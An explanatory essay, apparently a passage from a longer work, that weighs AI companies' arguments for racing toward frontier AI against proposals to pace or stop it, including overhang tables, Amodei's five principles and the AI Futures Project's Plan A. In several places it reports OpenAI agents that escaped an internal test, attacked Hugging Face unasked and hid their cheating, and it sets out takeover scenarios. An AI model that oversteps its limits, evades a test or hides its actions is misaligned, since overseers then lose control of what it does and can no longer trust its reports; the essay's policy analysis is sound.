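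These are good reasons to work near the frontier but much weaker reasons to be ahead of everyone else, and in its early days Anthropic acted as though it saw the difference. Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field.

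The value of a careful leader also depends on how hard AI safety is. *Core views on AI safety* describes three possibilities. If existing methods are nearly good enough, catastrophic accidents are unlikely whoever builds AI, and the choice of builder matters mostly for misuse and politics. If safety is difficult but achievable, a careful leader could make the difference between disaster and success. If nobody can control a system much smarter than people, nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn people. In that case, its work on more powerful models brings the danger closer and does good only if people believe the warning and stop.

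Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But Anthropic has warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Amodei's November essay, found no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice the problem in time, or to stop if he does. Mowshowitz also wanted a much better argument that Anthropic can build AI safely at all.

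This part of the case would be stronger if careful companies' models had clearly better safeguards than equally capable models from their rivals, and if companies with a lead gave up some of it to do safety work. It would be weaker if each careful company's arrival had sped up the others, or if researchers without frontier models had made the most useful discoveries about safety.

### Learning from use

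OpenAI argued in 2023 for releasing weaker systems on the way to AGI, rather than working in secret until it was finished, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Under this policy of iterative deployment, users find flaws and abuses that the developers didn't foresee. The developers fix what they can and use what they learned to build the next model. Meanwhile, employers, schools and legislators get used to the technology while mistakes still do little damage.

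In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a single moment, when systems went from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can learn very little from weak systems, and the best preparation is to practise being careful. OpenAI therefore held back GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It now thinks the first AGI will be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If so, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI added that people's opinions of ChatGPT's release depended on which of these two views they held.

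Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, and Brundage argued that this was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If he is right, a company can practice iterative deployment and still withhold a model for months, because the doctrine requires small steps but doesn't specify how quickly one must follow another.

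Developers learn from a failure only if somebody notices it. Anthropic compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. Users will report that a model got their tax return wrong, but they may not notice that a model far better than they are at programming has left a security flaw in their software.

The next model also has to fail in roughly the same ways as the last. OpenAI acknowledged that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also said that as the risks grow, it might give a model only to trusted users, or release what the AI makes but not the AI itself. Its 2023 post was vaguer, and promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared that post to a statement in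 which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison would be a little unfair to the later post, which at least describes what OpenAI might do, but neither post names a level of danger at which OpenAI would have to act.

Society also needs time to learn. If a company releases a model every six months and a legislature needs two years to pass a law, the company will release four models in the time it takes to pass one law. Faster releases give society more steps to learn from but less time to learn from each. So iterative deployment is a good argument for gradual progress but a poor one for rapid progress. OpenAI came close to saying this in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), when it suggested that studying AI systems could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

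A company can learn some of the lessons of deployment without releasing a model to the public. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI said that it had paused internal access to a model after its staff found failures that its tests had missed. It said this limited internal use had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

If this part of the case is right, dangerous behaviour should appear first in mild forms in weak models, and the fixes should also work on stronger ones. The argument would be weaker if strong models failed in ways weaker ones never did, or if companies kept releasing models with the same known flaws.

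### Starting while chips are scarce

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He compared studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers would learn more from a year with strong models than from a year spent waiting for them. It might then make sense to reach strong models early and improve them slowly.

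OpenAI made this argument in its 2023 post, and *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in full. Many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon rather than late, and for the takeoff after it to be slow rather than fast. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and to leave less of a "compute overhang", which is unused potential, such as stockpiled chips, that could produce a sudden jump in capability once development resumes.

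Suppose the world's computing capacity doubles every year, and the largest training run always uses the same share of it unless there is a pause. The table gives the size of the largest run as a multiple of today's.

| Year | No pause | Five-year pause, chips unaffected | Five-year pause, slower chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
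| 6 | 64 | 64 | 11 |

Without a pause, researchers get a somewhat larger model to study every year. If a five-year pause doesn't limit chip production, they have only today's models to study until it ends, and the next model is trained with 64 times the computing power. The pause delays a training run with 32 times today's computing power by at most a year, and researchers never get to study the models in between. OpenAI would have a strong case if these were the only considerations.

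In the last column, capacity doubles only every two years during the pause, because the chipmakers have lost some of their best customers. The jump is then about 11 times. A run of size 32 doesn't happen until the middle of year 7, two and a half years later than without a pause. Researchers get about a year and a half of gradual growth between the jump and that run.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, another LessWrong post, argues that the last column is more realistic. A pause would reduce investment in chips, research and the tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would have to rebuild all of these, often one after another. The post adds that a pause reduces researchers' time with strong models only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If the last stage before superintelligence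 would have taken two years without a pause, and catching up also takes two years, researchers lose none of that time.

Catching up may also be harder than the table suggests, because developers learn to train large models by training slightly smaller ones. Stein-Perlman (2023) raised this objection in *Cruxes for overhang* and suggested that governments could avoid the problem by raising a limit on training runs gradually instead of ending it suddenly.

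For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of overhang. The closest was the land speed record. World War II halted progress on the record in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 somebody put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. But carmakers buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so the pause in record attempts did not slow the development of jet engines. AI developers are among the biggest customers for AI chips, so a pause in AI development might slow progress in chips too. AI Impacts also noted that governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and resumed them under strict guidelines.

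This is decent evidence that a jump isn't the likely result of a pause, but it isn't proof. Few technologies have stopped for outside reasons while their main ingredient kept improving, and AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that capabilities could jump "almost overnight" when a pause ends, and that a longer pause would mean a bigger jump. It also predicts that society, foreseeing this, might never end the pause or might end it very slowly. Both fears are reasonable, but they can't both come true, because a jump requires the pause to end.

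The companies' behaviour fits poorly with this argument. The argument is for building AGI while chips are scarce, so that nobody can scale up very quickly at the end. A company that believed this should not rush to end the scarcity. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money for chip manufacturing, as Altman was doing. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI told investors that its early and aggressive buildout of computing capacity gave it an edge over Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. Anthropic was also expanding, and in April it announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of server capacity, as Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported.

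The companies could reply that busy chips aren't an overhang, and their chips were very busy that spring. Hindustan Times described Anthropic limiting access at peak times, and OpenAI abruptly closing Sora, its video generator, to free up computing power. But the closure also shows how fast a company can move chips between jobs. If developers paused their largest training runs and used the chips to serve customers, they could switch them back to training on the day the pause ended. Every new data centre therefore makes the possible jump bigger. The companies can't build as many as possible and then argue against a pause as if the resulting overhang were outside their control.

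It is unclear which column of the table a real slowdown would resemble. Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* that when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, an investment strategist expected spending on chips and power to continue much as before. That spending would build up an overhang. However, Parekh (2026) reported in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that by 30 November Anthropic was returning rented chips and SpaceX was cutting its rents. Lower rents may discourage chipmakers from expanding, but another developer can still rent the returned chips.

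Research ideas, like chips, can accumulate while training is delayed. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

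Fast progress can create overhangs too. In 2025 OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". Thompson (2026) argued in *Frontier Overhangs* that a slower pace would give the companies time to reduce the overhangs that advancing their models creates. If such gaps are the main danger, concern about overhangs is a reason to slow down.

The best test of OpenAI's argument would be a real pause in large training runs. The argument would look strong if chip production kept growing during the pause and the leading models returned to their old trend within months. It would mostly fail if investment fell or developers needed years to return to that trend.

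### The race to the top

Amodei calls the last part of the case the "race to the top." He means that one company shows that responsible practices are possible, and something like market pressure then spreads them to the others. He denies that the phrase means building safe AI before anyone else builds the unsafe kind, though it sounds that way.

The pressure comes partly from recruits. When engineers turn down other companies for Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell those companies why. Once a few have, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, which rivals can copy, and its analyses of risk, which help outsiders keep watch on the industry.

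Publication is probably the most dependable of these, because a good safety technique works for whoever copies it, and a rival can adopt it without admitting anything. Customers are less help, since they punish the failures that hurt them but may never learn of the ones that hurt strangers. *Don't rely on a race to the top* similarly argues that user complaints push a company to fix an unreliable model, but don't ensure that every important developer adopts safe enough practices. Meta, for example, published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, improvements by the others don't help much. The essay therefore recommends regulation to raise the minimum standard, with competition still improving the best practices.

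Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but doubts that recruits always give their real reasons. People who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may cite a safety practice as their reason for joining because they expect Anthropic to approve. Other companies then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But a rival that learns its lost recruits left for money or better colleagues will have less reason to keep the practice.

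Amodei admits a more serious problem. The race to the top works better for a company in the lead, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This acceleration is the $h$ in the earlier inequality. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. That might be worthwhile if the safety practices at "the top" were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but he thinks they are woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals who match Anthropic in both races will reach a dangerous technology sooner and without adequate precautions.

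One reply is that a company can compete on safety without having the most capable model. Amodei wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, only less powerfully. An engineer can prefer the lab with the second-best model for its safety practices, and a published safety method is just as useful if its inventor has a slightly weaker model. This answers the charge that the race to the top must speed up AI, but it also removes much of the reason for being first, and Mowshowitz uses the same admission against Anthropic. The case for leading then depends on how much more influence over safety first place brings, and how much more it speeds up AI. A company in second place can also speed up AI, because a leader with a rival close behind has a strong reason to hurry. A company far behind wouldn't make anyone hurry, but by Anthropic's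 own account it couldn't do the most important safety research.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Such sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but they can't show what OpenAI or Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed. The case for the strategy depends on comparing that with what those companies have actually done.

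The case for a race to the top would be stronger if rivals adopted demanding safety practices soon after Anthropic did, without a law requiring them, and kept those practices when they started to lose customers. It would count against this idea if rivals copied only the easy practices, or if Anthropic relaxed its own rules to keep up. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) raised that last worry when Anthropic narrowed its pledge to delay dangerous models. How much Anthropic speeds up its rivals is harder to measure, but the dates of their launches, and the size of the training runs they begin after each new Claude model, would give some idea.

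## The case for slowing the most advanced AI

Many people at frontier AI companies worry that AI could soon advance too fast for anyone to control, but they don't want their own company to be the only one that slows down. They want "pacing", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

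Suppose five companies are equally advanced and equally likely to cause a disaster. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff but removes at most a fifth of the danger. If all five slow down together, none falls behind the others, and the danger from all of them shrinks. So a company can refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, itself included.

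The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their views on slowing the race differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow it "to survive". Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sawyer signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

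They could all sign because they were requesting the ability to slow AI development, not an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired this wording, which also avoids saying how bad the worst case could be. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders expect automated AI research soon, but weak evidence that they wanted a slowdown in July. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

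### Hassabis's standards body

Earlier that month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US standards body that could apply such brakes. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers pay for and the federal government oversees. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* and Hindustan Times' *Future is not yet written* describe how it would work. The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and testers would check them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or evade their safeguards.

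Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the testers found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies would submit to an American body when the only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the US market. China wants a global organisation open to all countries instead.

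A bigger weakness is that a test before release comes too late for the danger the employees wrote about. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, including to help build its successor. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July were also taking part in an internal test. Hassabis did also want frontier companies to keep strong internal security and vet key staff.

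### Why Amodei changed his mind

By signing the letter, Amodei committed only to wanting the tools. On 12 September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must actually slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

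The two reasons are much stronger together. If AI were improving slowly, developers could treat the attack as a warning and fix its causes before agents became much more capable. Faster progress would also be less frightening if agents behaved well. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months combines both reasons, but it is his own judgment about a single incident and a trend.

He opposed a pause in 2023, when researchers had only weak models to study, but he argued that this objection no longer applies. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, better alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the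 study of what happens inside a model). This is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and slow down near the end.

Researchers will always learn more from stronger models, so this argument alone could justify putting off a pause year after year. To show when to stop waiting, it must also show that models are about to become too dangerous to learn from safely. Amodei thinks they are. But in objecting to a 2023 pause, he overlooks work that didn't depend on strong models. Governments could have spent the three years since then setting up the inspections and agencies he now says are urgent.

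Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down, and he immediately committed Anthropic to it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

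Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that this doesn't commit him to any particular policy. China may be harder to persuade, because Amodei's plan would have it slow down while it is behind and the United States is trying to keep it there.

### Five principles for a law

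By June 2026, when it published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had concluded that requiring developers to publish their safety practices was no longer enough. One company that ignored the rules could endanger everybody, and Amodei's second essay on pacing, dated 30 November, is largely an outline for legislation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

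The law would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News give the fullest accounts of its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It would have to report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, would test models for risks from biology, hacking and loss of control, and for risks to national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
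3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above a given level of capability unless safety had improved to match.

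Checks on training and internal use would close the gap in Hassabis's plan. Mowshowitz supports them, but thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework to comply with a California law and another "for real".

The speed limit is the most original of the five. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its successors without people but may be able to soon. He would effectively outlaw full recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study each new model before it works on the next. He compared the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

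Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system takes 180 days to build its successor, and each successor builds the next in half the time. The first five successors take nearly a year. The next five take 11 days in total, and the last of them takes about eight hours. Nobody could study these systems properly before they were obsolete. If work on each of the last five could start only after its predecessor had waited 60 days, the five would take about ten months. They would take 15 months with a 90-day wait, and less than 12 weeks with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone.

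These figures exaggerate the benefit, because staff and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait. A fast enough older model might even finish it before the wait ended. A company could also try to avoid the rule by training several slightly better models instead of one much better one. So the agency's power to extend the wait, and its definition of "much more capable", may matter more than whether Congress picks 60 days or 90.

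The wait would also shorten America's lead if China didn't adopt it. Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait shortened the lead by its full length, two to six waits would erase it. This is a good reason to seek an agreement with China before self-improvement gets very fast, though a country that is ahead can take the first wait or two on its own.

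Amodei considered two methods for the fifth principle, according to UA.News. The law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could set capability thresholds. He prefers thresholds, and would have an expert agency choose them. Computing power is easier to measure, and an inspector can check it before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective over time. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it is trained, so the agency would have to rely on forecasts to block a dangerous training run in advance.

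Amodei also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

### Limits even on aligned AI

A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on OpenAI's website. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. To measure capability, OpenAI favours using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text,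 alongside other tests.

Amodei's principles are meant to give safety work time to succeed. Altman and Brockman also want limits even if that work succeeds. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is a big change from June 2025, when Altman's plan was to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

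A perfectly aligned system would arguably, by definition, leave people in control if they wanted that, but they would have to take this on trust. If a system recommends a new economic policy and nobody can follow its reasons, voters can still reject the advice, but they can't judge it. After the system has been right a thousand times, they will probably stop trying to. People would also need to tell a perfectly aligned system from one that only seemed aligned, which gets harder as the system gets smarter. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

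Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI doesn't ask for a law either. Its leaders were more specific in 2023, when they proposed a yearly cap on capability growth and an international authority to inspect the largest projects. Without a specific limit or an inspector, any company can agree to the 2026 proposal without changing what it does.

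### Superintelligence in 2040

The most detailed plan for a slowdown came from outside the companies. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

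The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains its steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates they could find 98.5% of the chips. The governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, at the same rate, while companies continue to build and sell AI below it. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the greatest human experts. They keep these systems in secure data centres, monitor everything they do, and use them to work out how to align smarter AI.

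Alexander argued against waiting until 2100 because agreements between rivals rarely last, citing the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. If an agreement to slow AI collapses before researchers have solved alignment, the race starts again. A government might also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, although the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to become decisive.

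That decade depends on how fast AI methods improve. If developers learned to do twice as much with the same chips every year, then in about six years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them do now. If each doubling took two years, this would take about twelve. Plan A therefore includes measures to slow research into better methods. One commenter on the announcement thought these measures were too weak, because he expected that researchers who remained free to publish would probably discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to make it a crime to spread advanced AI research. Someone replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter would restrict the supply of chips much more severely, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

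Even under this slower plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Alexander uses these growth forecasts to argue that accelerationists would still get the cures and wealth they want, sooner than they expect. This argument will persuade only people who already believe that AI is about to become extremely powerful. Alexander concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI merely produces a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

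Plan A also differs from OpenAI's view of control. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI systems are aligned, governments would give those systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. People would still make everyday policy. Alexander's reason is that the remaining dangers, such as war and coups, would then come from people. Altman and Brockman would presumably see this as giving up the control they want to keep.

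| Proposal | What it would limit | Who decides | What triggers the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Release of frontier models in the US | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Failing tests before release |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new model to improve the next | Congress; an agency can extend the wait | A much more capable new model |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training and deployment | An expert agency | High capability without matching safety |
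| OpenAI's limits | How far superintelligence exceeds people | Not stated | Reaching a threshold without sufficient safeguards |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Capability of all advanced AI | The US and China together | Reaching the agreed ceiling |

Axios' *First look* described political obstacles to the plan, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Kokotajlo replied that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

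### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei believes what he writes but didn't want him to design the rules. He argued that every step of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise its commitments whenever they got in its way. He was especially critical of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and one whom Anthropic pays well has a reason to please it. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

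Amodei's November essay partly addresses this, since he now wants the law to require evaluators everywhere. Anthropic's June proposals also included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient ones, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported. The evaluators couldn't have financial ties to the company, though the company would still have to hire them. The regulator could better address the salary problem by collecting a fee from every frontier company and paying the evaluators itself.

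Founders of smaller companies worry about the regulator instead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. Like the accelerationists, he worries that rules would favour large companies, and he expects those companies to write the rules themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its position.

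Both Hassabis and Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which protects most start-ups but not one that grows large enough to challenge the leaders. Another reply, which UA.News attributes to the economist Alex Tabarrok, is that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. That is more reassuring about the essays than about the legislation. The details of a bill decide who benefits, and the public saw the details of one that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress only because somebody leaked a draft in October. One of the company's lobbyists then promised changes.

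Karpf wants a stronger government and Le Pogam fears one, so no version of the law will fully satisfy both. Congress could limit officials' power by writing exact thresholds into the law, but advances in AI would soon make them outdated. If Congress lets an agency choose the thresholds, as Amodei prefers, the agency can update them as AI changes but has more power to abuse. Letting courts overturn the agency's decisions and requiring it to publish its reasons would help with Le Pogam's worry.

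Other critics think pacing doesn't go far enough. Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz replied that this worry applies only to a halt that excludes those states. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it.

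## The case for stopping work on superintelligence

Mowshowitz's question is easy for people who think superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. They think every country should stop, because slower progress towards superintelligence only postpones the disaster. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, made a more practical objection to pacing on the day Amodei published his five principles. They argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators who approve models one at a time may let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reported.

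Prohibitionists disagree about how much should stop and for how long. Some want a temporary ban on making models more capable. Others would ban only superintelligence, permanently or until certain conditions are met.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known argument for a ban is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They mean the title literally, and apply it to any group, anywhere, that builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website). They therefore leave open the possibility that people could one day build it safely, with a much better understanding of AI.

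Their argument has three steps. The first is that training doesn't let developers choose a system's aims. The Future of Life Institute's podcast with Soares uses the book's phrase for this, "grown, not crafted". Training software adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and many different aims could produce the same good scores. The book compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants. A taste for sugar helped them survive, but people now drink soda that is sweet and has no calories. They also use contraception so they can have sex without having children. Someone who watched only our ancestors would have had trouble predicting this.

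The second step is that a system far more capable than people, with aims of its own, would get its way. It wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, because it would have uses for the land, energy and materials they need to live, and a reason to stop them from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say how it would win, but they don't think they have to, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict any of its moves.

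Third, developers can't try again if they fail. Engineers usually learn to build safe rockets from the ones that explode, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims would leave nobody to fix the next one. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the behaviour of a system too weak to take over the world doesn't show what it would do if it could.

The probability someone assigns to the conclusion depends on all three steps. Someone who gives each step a 95% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 86%, and someone who gives each only 50% still ends up at 12.5%. To dismiss the danger, a critic has to be confident that at least one step is false, rather than slightly doubtful of all three.

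### Which steps the critics reject

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their own work will destroy the world, object that the book doesn't provide evidence for the claim in its title. The objection is strongest against the first step of the argument, which relies on a loose analogy with evolution. Unlike evolution, developers can test a model and retrain it when they dislike the result. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this corrects the behaviour developers can see but leaves the aims behind it unknown.

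Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to the second step, accusing the book of building its conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If intelligence means skill at steering the world towards what one wants, a superintelligence beats everyone by definition. This is a fair point about the wording, but it doesn't settle whether AI companies are on course to build something with that skill, and several of them say they are.

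El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, rejected nearly all of this case. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he argued that in sixty years of speculation nobody has observed a machine that keeps improving itself, an AI with strategic awareness, or a misalignment that engineers couldn't reduce. He pointed out that models flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than ambition. He also found that performance rises smoothly with computing power. If that continues, developers may get many small failures to learn from before a large one, in which case the third step of the argument fails.

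He finished the paper in November 2025, and later events have weakened part of it. In the Hugging Face attack the following July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test and tried to hide their cheating, while admitting to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It is hard to describe that behavior as deference. On the third step, though, the attack supports both sides. People survived it and learned from it, as El Louadi would expect, but Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people survived because the agents were too weak to do anything worse.

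Other reviewers are less sure which step is wrong. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought the book left some of its premises half explained. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, called the underlying questions unsettled, a much milder criticism than calling the answers false. The essay *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* expects "low odds anyone dies", but also expects challenges serious enough to require global cooperation.

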